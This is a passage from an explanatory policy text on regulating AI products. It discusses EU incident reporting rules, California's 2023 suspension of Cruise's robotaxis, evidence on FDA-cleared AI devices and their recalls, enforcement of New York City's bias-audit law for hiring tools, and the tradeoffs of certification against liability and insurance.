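The provider must report before the deadline if it has already established that its system probably contributed, and it may send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. For medical devices such as the screener, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Harm to patients falls under medical device law, which has similar deadlines: 2 days for a serious threat to public health, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 15 for other serious incidents.

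These reporting deadlines run from when the maker becomes aware of the incident. A patient who loses sight two years after a wrong "no referral" message may never connect the two, and a maker that never checks on patients the system cleared can truthfully say it knew of no incident. The deadlines speed up reports of harm that somebody has noticed, but they give the maker no reason to look for more.

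Until the provider has informed the authorities, Article 73 also bars it from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later analysis of the cause. A provider that rolls back a faulty version should therefore keep the logs and an exact copy of that version.

Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system breaking the Act's rules must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. The article sets no deadline for the initial evaluation, which could easily take longer than the steps that follow.

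### California's suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Its permit allowed 300 cars, and NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles halved that number in August 2023 after a Cruise taxi hit a fire truck.

On 2 October another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over with her still underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023). Surve and colleagues explain that the car had not kept an adequate record of where she was, and that remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre ended.

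The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October, with immediate effect. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives the legal grounds, which include findings that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED reported that the company had failed to disclose full details of the collision. The suspension had no end date, but the DMV told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement and let it continue testing with a safety driver in the car.

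Halving the fleet in August was a weak response because it roughly halved the number of people exposed to the cars but did nothing about the risk on each trip. By contrast, the DMV was right to act on a single collision in October without waiting for statistics, because the car had followed a general rule to pull over after a crash, and every other car running the same software might have done the same.

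Testing with a safety driver let Cruise collect evidence that it had fixed the fault. The suspension also disrupted the public fairly little, because passengers could take an ordinary taxi. A clinic with no specialist nearby has no such easy substitute for its AI screener.

The 22-day delay between the collision and the suspension is harder to defend. The best evidence was in Cruise's own recordings, so the DMV's decision depended on what the company chose to show it. A permit could instead require the operator to send the complete recording of any injury to the regulator within a day. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December, and the driverless service never resumed.

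### Five measures of a regime

One well-handled suspension is little evidence about a whole regime. A government that wants to know whether certification works needs at least five measures.

| Measure | What to count | Why it is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of relevant systems in use that went through the assessment | Often nobody has a list of the systems in use |
| Bad systems caught | The share of all bad systems that assessors refuse or get fixed | Nobody knows how many bad systems they missed |
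| Good systems wrongly refused | The share of adequate systems that assessors refuse | Some makers give up before they apply |
| Time to detect harm | The time from the start of a fault to the first response | The average leaves out faults that nobody has found |
| Cost | Fees, trials, staff time and delay | Patients who wait for a better product do not send a bill |

Even good assessors can miss most bad tools if many of those tools are never assessed. Suppose employers use 1,000 hiring tools, of which 200 are bad, and assessors catch 80% of the bad tools they examine. If 60% of all tools are assessed, good and bad alike, assessors catch 96 bad tools, or 48% of the total. If makers of bad tools avoid assessment and only 30% of those tools are assessed, assessors catch 48, or 24%, and even perfect assessors would catch only 60, or 30%.

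### The evidence on American medical devices

Coverage is a smaller problem for medical devices, because makers generally need the FDA's permission to sell them. The main doubt is whether the agency requires enough evidence. Lunde found studies of patient outcomes for only three of 1,357 AI devices, and also looked for registered prospective trials, which recruit patients and then record what happens. Only 34 of the devices (2.5%) had links to such trials, and twelve had posted results.

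This is strong evidence that public proof of benefit is rare. Lunde's search could have missed trials registered elsewhere or under another product name, but even if the true number were three times as high, more than 92% of the devices would have no such trial.

The review does not show that the other devices are inaccurate. A maker can test accuracy on stored scans without registering a trial, and software that only removes noise from an image may not need a study that measures deaths. IDx-DR's trial would not count as a study of patient outcomes, though it did measure how often the system missed disease.

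Recalls give some evidence about what happens after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of these. In the United States, a recall can be a repair, such as a software fix, as well as a removal.

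Recalls seem to be concentrated soon after clearance, and a trial before clearance might have found the faults behind these early recalls. About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, 510(k), which relies on similarity to a device already on the market and does not require a prospective trial. The 43% could be misleading because many AI devices are too new to have had late recalls. Lee and colleagues also estimated the share of devices still without a recall after one, three and five years, a method that allows for this. Their figures imply that 3.4% of devices had a first recall in the first year, followed by about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

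It is less certain whether missing evidence leads to recalls. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren, Fraser and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Companies had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. Devices with missing clinical study information had a 39% higher recall rate than devices with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 16% lower to about 3.5 times as high, so the data are also compatible with no difference.

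A recall also requires somebody to notice the fault, so a faulty device that nobody monitors may never be recalled. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that the companies sell more units and have more staff looking for problems. The study also leaves out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the numbers.

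The trial search and the recall studies cannot show what share of bad devices the FDA catches, because they leave out the devices it refused and the faults nobody found. Researchers could estimate that share by drawing random samples of devices in use and devices the FDA refused, then testing both groups on new patients.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried a regime based on disclosure. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.7. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible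 discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing a very low ratio. Certification would require a pass mark, so the law is an imperfect test of it, but it provides better evidence on coverage and the quality of outside audits.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Most of the employers hire Cornell University graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

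These numbers don't prove widespread noncompliance, though they are consistent with it. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have commissioned an audit and hidden it. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers could rank applicants with identical software, and only the one that says it gives the ranking the most weight would need an audit. Outsiders cannot see how a recruiter weighs a score.

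Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 267 employers in their sample with open jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The compliance rate could be anywhere from 5%, if all 267 used covered tools, to 100%, if only those 14 did, and nothing on the employers' websites can narrow that range. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

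Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fines reach at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost far more. If the city had a 2% chance of catching a hidden audit, the expected fine would be about $11,000. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Such withholding would help explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8.

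Wright and colleagues recommend covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result, and collecting all audits in one place. The city could also require employers that claim an exemption to file a signed explanation, and inspect a random sample of those employers. The EU's AI Act does part of this by requiring providers that claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks to register. But it creates no record of providers that decide their product is not a recruitment tool at all.

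### The comptroller's audit

The city's enforcement was weak even where employers had published something. The New York State Comptroller audited the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which is responsible for enforcement, for the two years to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department reviewed 32 companies' bias audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and identified at least 17 potential problems.

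That comparison leaves out employers that published no audit, because the agency took its 32 companies from lists of employers that had published one. The agency relied on complaints to find the rest, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Applicants who don't know that software ranked them also have no reason to call.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the agency fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. Their firm sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. The agency declined the recommendations most likely to improve coverage, which were to study why it received so few complaints and to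 set up a process for finding violations without them.

The agency has since gained more money and staff, a new data analysis division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The agency counts algorithmic decision-making among its priorities. It may now find many more faults in published audits, but it will still have to investigate individual employers to find out which of them should have published one.

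### The case against certification

Opponents of certification worry that an approval can make people trust a product more than the evidence justifies. New York's audits show how this can happen. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits and found that 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Missing data can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and rejects another 60 applicants of unknown sex. If all 60 were women, the true ratio is 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case for each group, compared with 28% if the missing applicants resembled the known ones.

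Some audits did not use real applicants, and at least one used scores from a random number generator. Even so, one vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of any bias. One auditor gave "passed" verdicts to tools despite lacking demographic data on the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor gave a failing verdict.

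A sound certificate could also do harm if people stop checking the software. Suppose radiologists catch half of the cases an X-ray program misses. A program with 85% sensitivity then leaves 7.5% of cases undetected. If radiologists stop checking because the program is certified, a better program with 90% sensitivity leaves 10% undetected. Printing the measured error rate and the excluded patient groups on the certificate should help. A certifier can also require hospitals to test whether staff still notice wrong answers. Abolishing certificates would not solve the problem, because buyers would rely on the maker's advertising instead.

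Certification also favours large companies. If the screener's trial needs 2,830 patients at €200 each, it costs €566,000, which is €566 per clinic for a company with 1,000 customers and €28,300 for one with 20. Some good products will never reach the market as a result. Shared test sets and public funding for trials would reduce the cost without reducing the protection. Small companies should not get a lower pass mark, because a missed case does the same harm whoever made the software. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data, which would let a small company start selling in a few clinics and collect evidence there. The regulator would have to let such clearances expire when the data is missing, even if customers like the product.

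Another drawback is delay. If an update would raise the screener's sensitivity from 85% to 90% and approval takes six months, clinics with 10,000 cases a year will miss 250 cases during the wait that the new version would have caught. Approved change plans can shorten the wait, but the maker still has to test the update. Skipping the test would release good updates sooner, but it would also release bad ones, and the maker often cannot tell them apart beforehand.

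Some critics would rather let companies sell what they like and make them pay for the harm. Liability needs no advance approval, and it covers failures that no assessor thought to test for. It works well after a car crash, when the victim knows what happened. But a patient whose eye disease was missed by an AI screener has to discover the mistake, then prove that earlier treatment would have saved their sight. Suppose the screener causes 30 serious losses of sight a year, each worth €200,000 in damages, but only one victim in ten wins a claim. An improvement that prevented half of these losses for €1 million a year would be worth €3 million to patients but save the maker only €300,000, so the maker would have no financial reason to pay for it. A small company may also go bankrupt before it pays anyone.

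Compulsory insurance would deal with the bankruptcy problem, and insurers could charge careless makers more. But insurers' costs depend on successful claims, so they would undervalue hidden harm for the same reason makers do. They would also need test results to price a new product. American fire insurers had this problem with electrical equipment in the 1890s and backed a testing laboratory, Underwriters Laboratories, which became one of the world's best-known certifiers. Liability and insurance therefore seem more useful alongside certification than in place of it, at least for products whose errors people rarely notice. They are probably enough on their own for software that sorts incoming documents into folders, where users can see and undo mistakes.
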